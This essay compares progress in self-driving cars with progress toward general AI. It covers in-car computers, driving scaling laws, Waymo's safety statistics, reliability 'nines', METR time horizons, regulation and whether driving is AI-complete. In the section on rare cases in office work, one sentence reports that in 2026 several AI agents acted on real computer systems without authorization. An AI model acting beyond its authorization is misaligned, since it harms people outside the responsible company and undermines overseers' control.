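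AI4 may turn out to be too small as well. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has said AI4's memory limits how much context the network can use, according to Not a Tesla App. Tesla plans to double the memory to 64 GB in 2027. Musk says AI4 is enough for "much better than human safety", as BGR's *Elon Musk Claims Tesla's New Samsung AI Chip Will Be 40x Faster* reports, but Tesla gave buyers a similar assurance about HW3.

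Tesla's plans also suggest that Kokotajlo overestimated the price of a tenfold larger network. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026) reports that Musk promised the next major version of Tesla's driving software would have ten times as many parameters as the current "small model". Tesla does not intend to put its next chip, AI5, into cars soon, so the larger network would have to run on AI4, and existing owners would get it without new hardware. But Tesla had not released this version by April 2026 and has not published technical specifications for the networks. After an earlier announcement of a tenfold increase, Notebookcheck guessed in *Tesla's next FSD model to be 10x larger as legal trouble grows* that the result would be in the range of the leading AI models. That is hard to believe, because AI4's memory holds at most 32 billion parameters at one byte each, while the largest language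 models have trillions.

Waymo's cars carry a more elaborate computer, with liquid cooling and two halves that can each take over if the other fails. Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) notes that it must all fit in the trunk and run off the car's battery, so Waymo has done something close to what Bouchard suggested to Tesla. Waymo says its custom chips alone perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a set of live notes from a chip conference, gives 160 trillion operations and less than 75 W for a single chip. If both figures are right and count operations the same way, each car has at least seven of these chips. Seven would draw up to about 500 W, the same as the extra computer in the example above.

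A taxi company can also afford a computer that would be too expensive for a private owner. Waymo's cars in California give at most 24 rides a day. At that rate, a computer that costs an extra $20,000 and lasts five years adds about 46 cents to the cost of each ride. An added cost of tens of thousands of dollars, Kokotajlo's figure, is therefore a much bigger obstacle to selling self-driving cars than to running robotaxis.

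Waymo has increased its cars' computing power 20-fold in eight years, or about 4.5-fold every four years. In 2023, Kokotajlo expected the computation behind the largest language models to grow about a hundredfold in the following four years. If he was even roughly right, the gap between data centres and the computers in cars is widening, although the cars' computers are improving quickly by most other standards.

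### Scaling laws for driving

Kokotajlo inferred the value of model size from the history of AI in general. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo later tested it on driving in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using data from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers.

Each network received five seconds of a simplified traffic scene: the lines of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of road users. It then had to predict how eight of those road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The researchers set seven budgets of training computation. To find the best network size for each budget, they compared large networks trained on fewer examples with small networks trained on more.

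The prediction error fell smoothly as the budget grew. It followed the curve

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where L is the error, C is the computation, a and b are constants fitted to the results (b is negative), and L∞ is the error that would remain however large C became. The researchers also let the networks drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a failure when the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had made. The number of failures also fell with more computation, so larger budgets improved the driving as well as the predictions.

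This supports the premise that size helps, but at any given budget, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language. They also point out that most driving is uneventful, so a network needs a lot of data to encounter less common situations. They conclude that companies can improve the network in the car by spending more on data and training, because the best network remains fairly small.

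In their results, the best number of parameters grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to C^0.44, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, the best network would have about four times the parameters and train on nearly three times the examples. A company would need about 1,500 times the computation and 25 times the examples before a network 100 times larger became the best choice. If the trend continues that far, some companies may run short of useful driving data before their models become too large for the car's computer.

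The trend may not continue that far. The budgets covered only a little more than two orders of magnitude, and even the largest network was tiny by the standards of 2026. The networks were also given a tidy description of the scene, so the study left out the work of producing one from camera images and other sensor data. A network that does both jobs might need to be much larger.

### Large models that stay in the data centre

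A car can benefit from a model that is too large to run on its own computer. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company first trains large "teacher" models and then uses them to train smaller "student" models, a method called distillation. The teachers are too large to make decisions in a moving car, and too large for Waymo to use in the cloud when it simulates hundreds of millions of miles.

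Distillation weakens Kokotajlo's argument because the car's computer limits the computation available to run a network, not the computation used to train it. How much it weakens the argument depends on how much of the teacher's ability the student keeps. Waymo says the students retain the teachers' superior performance, but its description includes no figures comparing the two.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a network that takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what matters in the scene and then plans a path. Its performance improved consistently as NVIDIA increased its size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. In difficult cases it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that didn't reason first. In road tests it responded in 99 milliseconds, fast enough for ordinary driving, but according to *Training Cars to Reason*, an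 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it was running on a workstation graphics card.

Later models in the series benefit much less from size. In August 2026 NVIDIA released a version with 34 billion parameters and compared it with two that had 10 billion.

| Model | Parameters | Error in planned path | Simulated driving score | Reasoning about unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
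| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 | not given |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 0.414 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 0.433 |

The first two versions were the same size, but the second's error was 25% lower after changes that included further training by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. More than tripling the size then reduced the error by less than 1%, and the ranges of the driving scores overlap. The largest model also had more driving video to learn from, so this isn't a clean test of size, but the extra video should have helped it. The largest model needs about 75 GB of memory, more than twice what AI4 has, and NVIDIA intends it as a teacher for smaller networks.

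OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5, though, scored 0.502 on reasoning about unusual road scenes, well above NVIDIA's largest driving model. The two models differ in training and probably in size, so the result does not isolate the effect of either difference. It suggests that large general models are better at understanding unusual scenes, even though they cannot steer a car through them.

Waymo divides the work similarly. A fast network combines data from all the sensors and handles immediate reactions, while a vision-language model, which can interpret images and reason in words, helps with rare situations. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that such models are too slow for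 real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own.

Memory bandwidth explains much of the slowness. A language model normally has to read all its parameters again for each word or part of a word it writes. With AI4's bandwidth, a model of 10 billion one-byte parameters could write at most 38 of these pieces a second. A 40-piece explanation would take just over a second, during which a car at 60 mph would travel 28 m.

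### Lidar, cameras and maps

Jim Babcock, who writes on LessWrong as jimrandomh, explained the slow arrival of self-driving cars differently. Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so their task is easier than that of a human driver, who must judge distance by eye. Until shortly before he wrote, Tesla had used 1.2-megapixel black-and-white cameras, which made its software's task harder, like driving with poor eyesight and no glasses. Babcock concluded that Tesla's difficulties were probably not caused by its neural networks and revealed little about the state of AI.

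His point matters for the size argument because better sensors reduce the computation a car needs. A network with lidar does not have to work out the shape of the street from flat images. Maps also help, and Waymo says its detailed maps let the onboard computer focus on what is moving or new, such as a detour. Waymo's success with a small computer therefore doesn't show that the same computer could drive as well with cameras alone.

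Poor cameras can explain only part of Tesla's slow progress. Tesla has had better cameras for years, yet its driverless fleet was still small in the autumn of 2026. Musk also attributed HW3's failure to its memory, not its cameras.

Waymo and Tesla still disagree about whether cameras are enough. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI cannot fully make up for inadequate sensing. Waymo found that its models perceived the road far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion and that the debate remains open. Waymo's sixth-generation system does need fewer sensors, with 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations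 with sixth-generation Driver*.

People drive without lidar, so eyesight is enough for a driver with a human brain, but nobody has shown whether cameras are enough for a network that can run on a car's computer. If Tesla matched Waymo's safety record using only cameras and its AI4 computer, the result would be far stronger evidence against Kokotajlo's argument than anything Waymo has done.

Another LessWrong user replied to Babcock that the main difference was how companies built their software. Language models were single networks trained end to end, while self-driving companies still combined many specialised modules with hand-written rules, partly out of habit and partly because they needed extreme reliability. The industry has since moved towards the language-model approach. Tesla and two younger companies, Wayve and Waabi, use networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands.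 Waymo has replaced many small models with a few large ones, but keeps a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale.

### Waymo's record and the size argument

If Waymo's own analysis of its safety record is right, an onboard network can drive at least as safely as people do in mapped cities, given lidar and occasional remote assistance. That would count against Kokotajlo's doubt that a network small enough for a Tesla could ever drive as well as a person. He conceded part of the point in August 2023, when he wrote that "ants are driving cars fairly well these days, so to speak".

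Waymo could supply many more rides with the kind of computer its cars already carry, so the argument about model size is a poor reason to expect a long wait for a million rides a day. The claim about Tesla's computer could still be true, because Waymo uses different hardware and sensors.

The argument is stronger for Level 5. Waymo's remote assistance lets a car get help from a human brain, which is much larger than the model running on the computer in the trunk. A large AI model in a data centre could in principle replace the human assistant, since a stopped car can wait for an answer. One of Kokotajlo's readers described this as "a God advising the ant", and added that anyone building it would really be doing AGI research.

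Remote advice is little help at high speed. The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* reports that Waymo issued a recall after its cars drove into highway construction zones 13 times. A car that fails to recognise a closed lane at 60 mph has to correct the mistake with its onboard network. A larger network might have recognised the closures, but the improvement between NVIDIA's two 10-billion-parameter models suggests that a better-trained network of the same size might have too.

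## The cost of errors and the problem of rare cases

Waymo's 13 construction-zone errors led to a recall because any one of them could have killed someone. A chatbot can make 13 mistakes in an afternoon, and its users mostly correct them and carry on. Kokotajlo's argument about errors rests on this difference. Driving requires more reliability than most general work, so an AI system could be good enough for most jobs while still being too dangerous to drive.

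### Indestructible cars

Kokotajlo imagined a world where cars and people are indestructible and bounce off each other. A robotaxi there might take 20% longer to arrive because of all the collisions, but the ride would be much cheaper. He also imagined the reverse, where companies had to shut down any chatbot that had threatened or insulted more than ten users. Under that rule, Microsoft's Bing and every other chatbot would have disappeared. Both examples change only the penalty for a mistake and leave the technology the same.

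A high penalty also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Kokotajlo compared a robotaxi company to DeepMind training AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, if the training run had to end after the tenth lost game. He acknowledged that a driving network can crash freely in simulation and learn from recordings of real roads. But a simulator may leave out the unusual events that cause real crashes.

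The thought experiment does not account for a car's ability to stop, which can turn a dangerous mistake into a short delay. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. Across all its cities, Waymo has had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so stops for help are about 7,000 times as common. Most failures of a driverless taxi therefore waste a few minutes, as most office mistakes do, and making the cars indestructible would not prevent them. Kokotajlo's argument applies to errors that a car's software does not detect in time, and to fast roads, where stopping can be dangerous.

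### How many miles show that a car is safe

Deaths are so rare per mile that a clean record has to be very long before it means much. Suppose a fleet causes an average of λ deaths per mile, and the deaths are independent of each other. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then

e^(−λn)

If a fleet's death rate is λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is therefore about 3/n. A fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record.

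American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate shows that self-driving cars would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to establish, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock got 275 million because they used the 2013 rate of 1.09. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report came out, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven only about 1.3 million miles.

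Even 250 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are probably no more deadly than human drivers. To show that they are safer, Kalra and Paddock used the formula

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the cars' true rate. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the cars' death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, the test needs about 11 billion miles. If it is 50% lower, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion. Injuries are much more common, so a fleet could match the human rate of reported injuries after only 3.9 million miles without one.

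Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not use test driving to prove that their cars would kill fewer people before releasing them. Waymo did not prove this before release, and it carried passengers for years before reaching 271.3 million driverless miles at the end of June 2026. At its pace of around 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed RAND's 275 million in July.

That milestone does not show parity on deaths, because Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Waymo's software did not cause that crash, but the death still belongs in a count that ignores fault. With one death, the distance needed to show parity rises from 250 million to about 395 million miles, and with two, to about 525 million.

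By the same arithmetic, a low death count proves little so far. A fleet matching the national rate would be involved in an average of about 3.3 deaths over 271.3 million miles, but about 16% of the time it would be involved in one or none by chance. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to test deaths separately, and its published figures combine them with serious injuries.

### Waymo's crash record

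The evidence on injuries is much stronger. The best peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), whose *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covers 56.7 million driverless miles. They took the human crash rate from police reports and traffic data for the areas where Waymo operates, and counted only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars used, which excluded freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

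According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over that distance than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Its researchers read the crash reports and decided which incidents would have been serious enough for a police report. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles, and 900,509 in about 222 billion miles of human driving, or 4.1 per million.

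| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury to a pedestrian | 92% fewer |
| IIHS, July 2026 | about 50 million | Serious enough for a police report | 68% fewer |
| IIHS, July 2026 | about 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

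The last row is based on very few events. Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The police classify the severity of these crashes, and Waymo leaves out any whose police report it cannot obtain, so Waymo's true number could be slightly higher.

Estimates of how much safer Waymo's cars are than human drivers can depend heavily on method, as in San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate there was only 35% below the human rate, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of the three cities, at 90%. The two studies count different types of crash over different periods. Waymo also uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for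 San Francisco, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix.

Waymo's human benchmark includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes. Benchmark errors could change the size of the advantage but are unlikely to explain all of it.

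Another complication is that a driverless car has no driver to injure, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California have no rider either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers listed this as a limitation of their study, since it can lower the injury rate without making the driving any better. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle were 82% less common than the human benchmark, which suggests that empty seats explain little of the difference.

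The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study that Waymo describes as still under peer review, its cars drove 25 million miles with 90% fewer insurance claims for injuries than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because traffic data do not record how far they drive. Waymo has therefore shown that its cars are safer than the average driver, which is a lower standard than being safer than a careful driver.

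None of these comparisons covers heavy snow or freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes according to the IIHS study. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to Waymo's reliance on urban roads it has mapped in advance. The figures also combine years of software versions, so they do not describe the current version alone. However, Hubbard found that Waymo's collisions in California, including the slightest contact, fell from 291 to 201 in the third quarter of 2026 even though its cars drove 18% further.

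### Recalls and failures in unusual situations

Self-driving cars can have a low average crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one particular situation. In 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. In December of that year it announced another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A later recall concerned construction zones. All three required only a software update, and all three involved familiar things that drivers don't often encounter.

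Rare cases cause particular trouble for a fleet because every car runs the same software. When one person misunderstands the rule about school buses, other drivers do not repeat the mistake, but a gap in Waymo's software affects thousands of cars until engineers fix it. The fix then reaches every car, whereas each new human driver has to learn separately.

A shared weakness can also affect many cars at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed thousands of such junctions that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed and cars blocked the streets. Waymo suspended the service. An average of four assistance stops per 100 rides is a poor guide to how many remote assistants the company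 needs on its worst day.

Failures like this can do harm without causing a crash. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The federal reporting rules cover crashes, so delays to emergency vehicles rarely enter the data behind the comparisons in the table. Waymo's cars injure fewer people in collisions, but the harm they do by stopping in the wrong place has not been measured as well.

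### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, says such cases take so long to remove because each additional "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work. He called this the "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three, so each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures.

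A good demonstration gives little indication of how much work is left. Karpathy pointed out that Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986. He also recalled that after a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, he thought the technology was very close. He estimated that the team at Tesla added two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, and that there were more to go.

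If p is the chance of failure in a mile, the number of nines is −log₁₀ p. The table applies this formula to the events described above.

| Event | Average distance between events | Nines per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car stops for remote assistance, California | about 200 miles | 2.3 |
| Waymo car has any collision, California | about 170,000 miles | 5.2 |
| Human driver has an injury crash, Waymo's benchmark | about 265,000 miles | 5.4 |
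| Waymo car has an injury crash | about 1.5 million miles | 6.2 |
| Someone dies, US average | about 83 million miles | 7.9 |

By this measure, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes equals about three-quarters of a nine. Its cars have a little over two nines of reliability per mile if every assistance stop counts as a failure, and a little over six if only injury crashes count. A company could spend years reducing assistance stops without noticeably reducing injury crashes, or the reverse.

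Karpathy's claim about equal effort is a rule of thumb from experience, and he gave no measurements for it. Later nines may be harder, because when failures become ten times rarer, a fleet has to drive ten times as far to encounter the same number of them. A growing fleet can cover the extra distance. By June 2026, Waymo's total distance had risen almost fivefold from the 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed study. Simulation also helps, provided engineers already know which situation to simulate.

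The required number of nines of reliability also depends on the size of the industry. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove about eight miles in California for every completed ride. At that ratio, a million rides a day would mean about eight million miles, and at the national death rate the cars would be involved in a death roughly every ten days. If they were five times safer, they would be involved in one about every 50 days.

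Kokotajlo wrote in 2023 that robotaxi companies had to operate as though a fatal error could never happen, or could happen only once or twice. No plausible technology would make so few fatal errors at the scale of his million-rides test. Either the public accepts some deaths from robotaxis, as it does from human drivers, or the industry stays small. The end of Cruise's service supports the second outcome, although Cruise had also misled regulators about the crash that led to it. Waymo's continued growth through several recalls suggests that the public and officials will tolerate some failures from a company with a good overall record.

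### Rare cases in office work

The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that employers also pay people to handle rare cases. The LessWrong reader who found his definition of a remote worker vague argued that most of what people do at work needs far less intelligence than they have, but companies hire them for the small share of situations that nobody wrote down in advance. A chatbot may already answer routine questions better than the average support agent, but it can replace the agent only if it also recognises when to depart from the script or pass a customer to someone else.

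Karpathy makes a similar point about software. He agrees that errors do little harm in casual programming, where a person asks an AI system for a small program and tries it out. But in code that a large company depends on, a mistake can open a security hole and expose the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. He considers the possible harm from bad software almost unbounded, whereas the harm from a car crash is terrible but limited. Software also covers many more kinds of task than driving, so it has more rare cases to handle.

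Patel added that speed makes errors more frequent. Suppose a careful engineer makes one catastrophic mistake in seven years. A thousand such engineers, or a thousand equally reliable AI agents working at the same pace, would cause a catastrophe about every two and a half days. But agents work faster, and a company can run many more of them, so catastrophes would happen more often. In 2026 several AI agents acted on real computer systems without authorization, which shows that errors in purely digital work can harm people outside the company responsible.

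Present AI systems are also far less reliable than the best-known measure of their progress suggests. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, which it calls the system's time horizon. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate but only about 15 minutes at 80%. The gap has been wider for some later models.

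METR fits a curve in which success declines with the logarithm of task length. With a fourfold gap between the two horizons, the curve takes a simple form:

p / (1 − p) = h / t

A system that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 36 seconds, and 99.9% only on tasks of under four seconds. METR's tests were not designed to measure such extremes, so these numbers indicate only the scale of the gap.

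The formula also gives a version of the march of nines, because at a fixed task length each further nine requires a horizon about ten times longer. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, a range that covers most estimates of the trend, each nine takes 13 to 23 months. That would be fast by Karpathy's standard, but going from success on half of all week-long projects to success on 99.9% of them would still take several years.

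Kokotajlo's argument holds up well against part of this objection, because in most digital work there is time between an error and the harm it does. A programmer can test code before releasing it, and an accountant can check a payment before sending it, but there is no time to review a car's decision when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong and an automatic check catches 90% of those errors. The check then reduces undetected errors from 10% of results to 1% without any improvement in the agent. It will miss more errors if it has the same weaknesses as the agent.

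Patel raised another difference that favours general AI. Self-driving companies spent much of their time teaching cars to recognise objects and understand situations such as a person waving traffic down a side road. Large models already have much of this common sense, so extending them to a new job might be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is difficult but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not convinced, because he thinks language models still have many gaps and do not generalise as well as the comparison assumes. He accepted, however, that digital products spread far more easily than physical ones.

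The strength of the argument therefore depends on the definition of general AI. It works well for a system that does most office tasks and lets people check the important ones. Under Kokotajlo's remote-worker definition, the system has to beat the best humans at every important remote task, including the few where mistakes are catastrophic, such as running a hospital's computer network. A system that still needs a person to check its work has not fully replaced the worker. Useful AI can arrive sooner because most errors do little harm, but a full replacement still has to go through the march of nines.

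### Whether robotaxis still face more regulation

In 2023 Kokotajlo observed that a company could build a general AI and connect it to the internet without reporting it to anyone. He expected AI to face more rules in the future, but fewer than robotaxis. By late 2026 his observation was out of date, but his prediction was still mostly right.

Robotaxi companies in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA even when the damage is minor. California also requires permits from two agencies. One of them, the Public Utilities Commission, had to approve Waymo's expansion in August 2026. The state can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise. However, CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS considers the federal monitoring system inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars.

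The rules for advanced AI mostly require disclosure. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. Neither law requires developers to get a permit before releasing a model. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model after its release, whereas California decides in advance where a robotaxi may carry passengers.

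A company can therefore offer a new model to customers throughout California on the day it is ready, while Waymo needs approval to take passengers in Sacramento. This difference supports Kokotajlo's prediction, but the extra rules have not been the main thing slowing Waymo. It received its approval and is still opening the new areas gradually. Accidents have mattered more, since one crash and its aftermath stopped Cruise within weeks.

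The prediction is also less fair than it looks, because it compares permission to build general AI with permission to operate robotaxis. A company doesn't need a taxi permit to train driving software in a data centre. A program that replaced remote workers would be subject to the rules that already govern their professions, including medicine, law and financial advice. However, a laboratory could satisfy the remote-worker definition before dealing with any of those rules.

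## Whether general intelligence includes driving

Kokotajlo's points about onboard computers and lethal errors suggest that driving is unusually hard for a machine. But if general AI must be able to drive, every obstacle to driving is also an obstacle to general AI, so general AI cannot arrive first, however hard driving is.

### Driving as a lower bound

In May 2019 Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, called a self-driving car "a lower bound on human level intelligence". He did not claim that a car needs human-level intelligence to drive. His point was that a machine with such intelligence ought to be able to drive, so general AI cannot arrive before the first machine that can. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

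- A general AI can do whatever a typical person can do.
- A typical person can drive.
- General AI therefore cannot exist before a machine that can drive.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows however hard driving turns out to be. Bouchard also expects engineers to solve driving early on the way to general AI, but this is less certain because it depends on driving being one of the easier things people do.

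Brooks also used the argument to date general AI. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then ran the start-up Aurora, expected driverless cars to join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years", or by 2049 to 2069. Brooks concluded that a group of experts whose average forecast for general AI was 2099 were wildly optimistic. Urmson's range ends 30 years before 2099, so this conclusion also depends on Brooks's claim that driving is a very low bound, far easier than the rest of what people do.

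One of Brooks's readers objected that Urmson had described small driverless fleets within about five years, followed by a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that the early fleets would be confined to limited areas and that Urmson's longer estimate was for Level 5. But Urmson had said the technology would "phase in" over those decades, which sounds more like a forecast of how quickly driverless cars would spread. Such a forecast doesn't limit how soon general AI could arrive, because general AI has to be able to drive but doesn't have to replace the world's cars.

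If general intelligence includes driving, the lack of fully self-driving cars is evidence that general AI has not arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta, made this argument in November 2026 in reply to Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence was already here, according to Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu news outlet. His reply is fair if superintelligence means a machine that can do everything people can, but it would not refute the narrower claim that a program was better than people at office work.

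### Where the argument fails

Whether the first premise is true depends on the definition of general AI. When a reader suggested that driving might be more of a reflex than a form of reasoning, Brooks answered that a system unable to do what humans can be taught to do is not as general as a human, and so is not AGI. Under his definition, general AI could not arrive before reliable autonomous driving, but it could under Kokotajlo's remote-worker definition, which leaves out physical work.

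People can have general intelligence without being able to drive. Blind people, for example, cannot drive an ordinary car. Brooks could reply that they lack only eyesight, which a machine can get from cameras. But a 14-year-old who can see also has general intelligence and has not yet learned to drive. If general AI means a system that can be taught whatever people can be taught, it could exist before anyone had taught it to drive. The delay might be short, since the system would presumably learn quickly.

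LeCun disputes that human abilities define generality. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that he called humans "extremely specialised" at a summit in February 2026. In his view, we think of ourselves as general only because we cannot imagine problems we cannot understand. If he is right, human skills are one specialised set among many. An AI could then surpass people at a huge range of valuable work and still lack some skills that people happen to have, possibly including driving.

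The remote-worker definition may include driving after all, because some people drive cars remotely as a job. If remote driving is one of the important tasks in the definition, a general AI has to do it better than the best remote drivers, with the same camera images and network delay. General AI as Kokotajlo defines it could then not arrive before AI that can drive.

One of Kokotajlo's readers argued that if people can build robotaxis, then a program that beats the best engineers can design one, write its software and send the plans to a factory. This makes a long gap after general AI unlikely, apart from the time needed to manufacture and test the cars. Under this argument, general AI could still arrive first and then develop the driving system.

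A system could also be generally intelligent but too slow to drive. Even if it couldn't brake in time for a child, it could still match people at most intellectual work, which seldom requires split-second reactions.

A fast enough system might still cost too much. Suppose a general AI used $200 of computing for each hour of driving, while a human driver cost $25. The AI would satisfy Brooks's premise, but no taxi company would use it. The lower-bound argument therefore applies to the first machine that can drive, but doesn't establish when the million-rides test will be met.

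### Whether driving is AI-complete

Several of Brooks's readers thought that full self-driving would need something close to general AI. Their view reverses the lower-bound argument. A task is AI-complete if only a system with general intelligence can do it fully. If reliable driving is AI-complete, it cannot come before general AI. Brooks replied that he had not argued for this view and was unsure whether Level 5 required full general intelligence.

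The argument that driving is AI-complete is that anything people do can happen on a road. A driver will eventually meet a parade, a fight, a handwritten detour sign or a police officer shouting instructions. Rules written in advance cannot cover every such event, so the driver has to understand what is happening. If enough situations require a broad understanding of people and objects, only a general system can handle them reliably.

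A reader of *AGI Has Been Delayed* gave a good example of how driving can require understanding what people want. A 16-year-old on his first solo drive sees children playing soccer on a lawn, and the ball rolls into the street ten yards ahead of him. He brakes because a child may run after it. In winter, he sees children building snowmen, and a snowball the size of a soccer ball rolls into the street. It looks and moves like the ball, but he drives over it because nobody chases a snowball.

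A car could avoid hitting a child in both cases by braking for anything round, without understanding children. It would sometimes stop for a snowball, which would annoy the passenger and slightly raise the risk of a collision from behind. Caution can replace understanding in many rare cases, as long as the car does not stop so often that it becomes an obstacle.

Driving is also narrower than most jobs in some ways. Brooks's readers quoted Alex Kendall of the self-driving company Wayve, who said that a driver basically chooses between left, right, straight on and stop, and needs no long-term memory or strategy. Jeff Schneider, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that a car has to look only a few seconds ahead and gets constant feedback on its driving. In a research project, by contrast, it can take months to find out whether the first decision was a mistake.

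The same discussion quoted two AI researchers who disagreed about rare cases. François Chollet argued that no realistic amount of data covers everything a car can encounter, while Wojciech Zaremba thought that Tesla's half a million cars would supply enough. Even if Chollet is right, driving may not be AI-complete, because a car needs some ability to handle unfamiliar situations, but perhaps much less than a person has. A LessWrong reader who thought drivers must anticipate other road users guessed that a computer as powerful as the brain of a cat or small dog might be enough.

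The best reply to the claim that driving is AI-complete is that a car does not have to drive perfectly to be safer than a person. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 95 from ordinary mistakes such as looking at a phone and five from situations that require general intelligence. A self-driving car that avoids 90% of the ordinary crashes but has five times as many of the difficult ones would have 9.5 + 25 = 34.5 crashes. It could have 18 times as many difficult crashes as people do and still be slightly safer overall.

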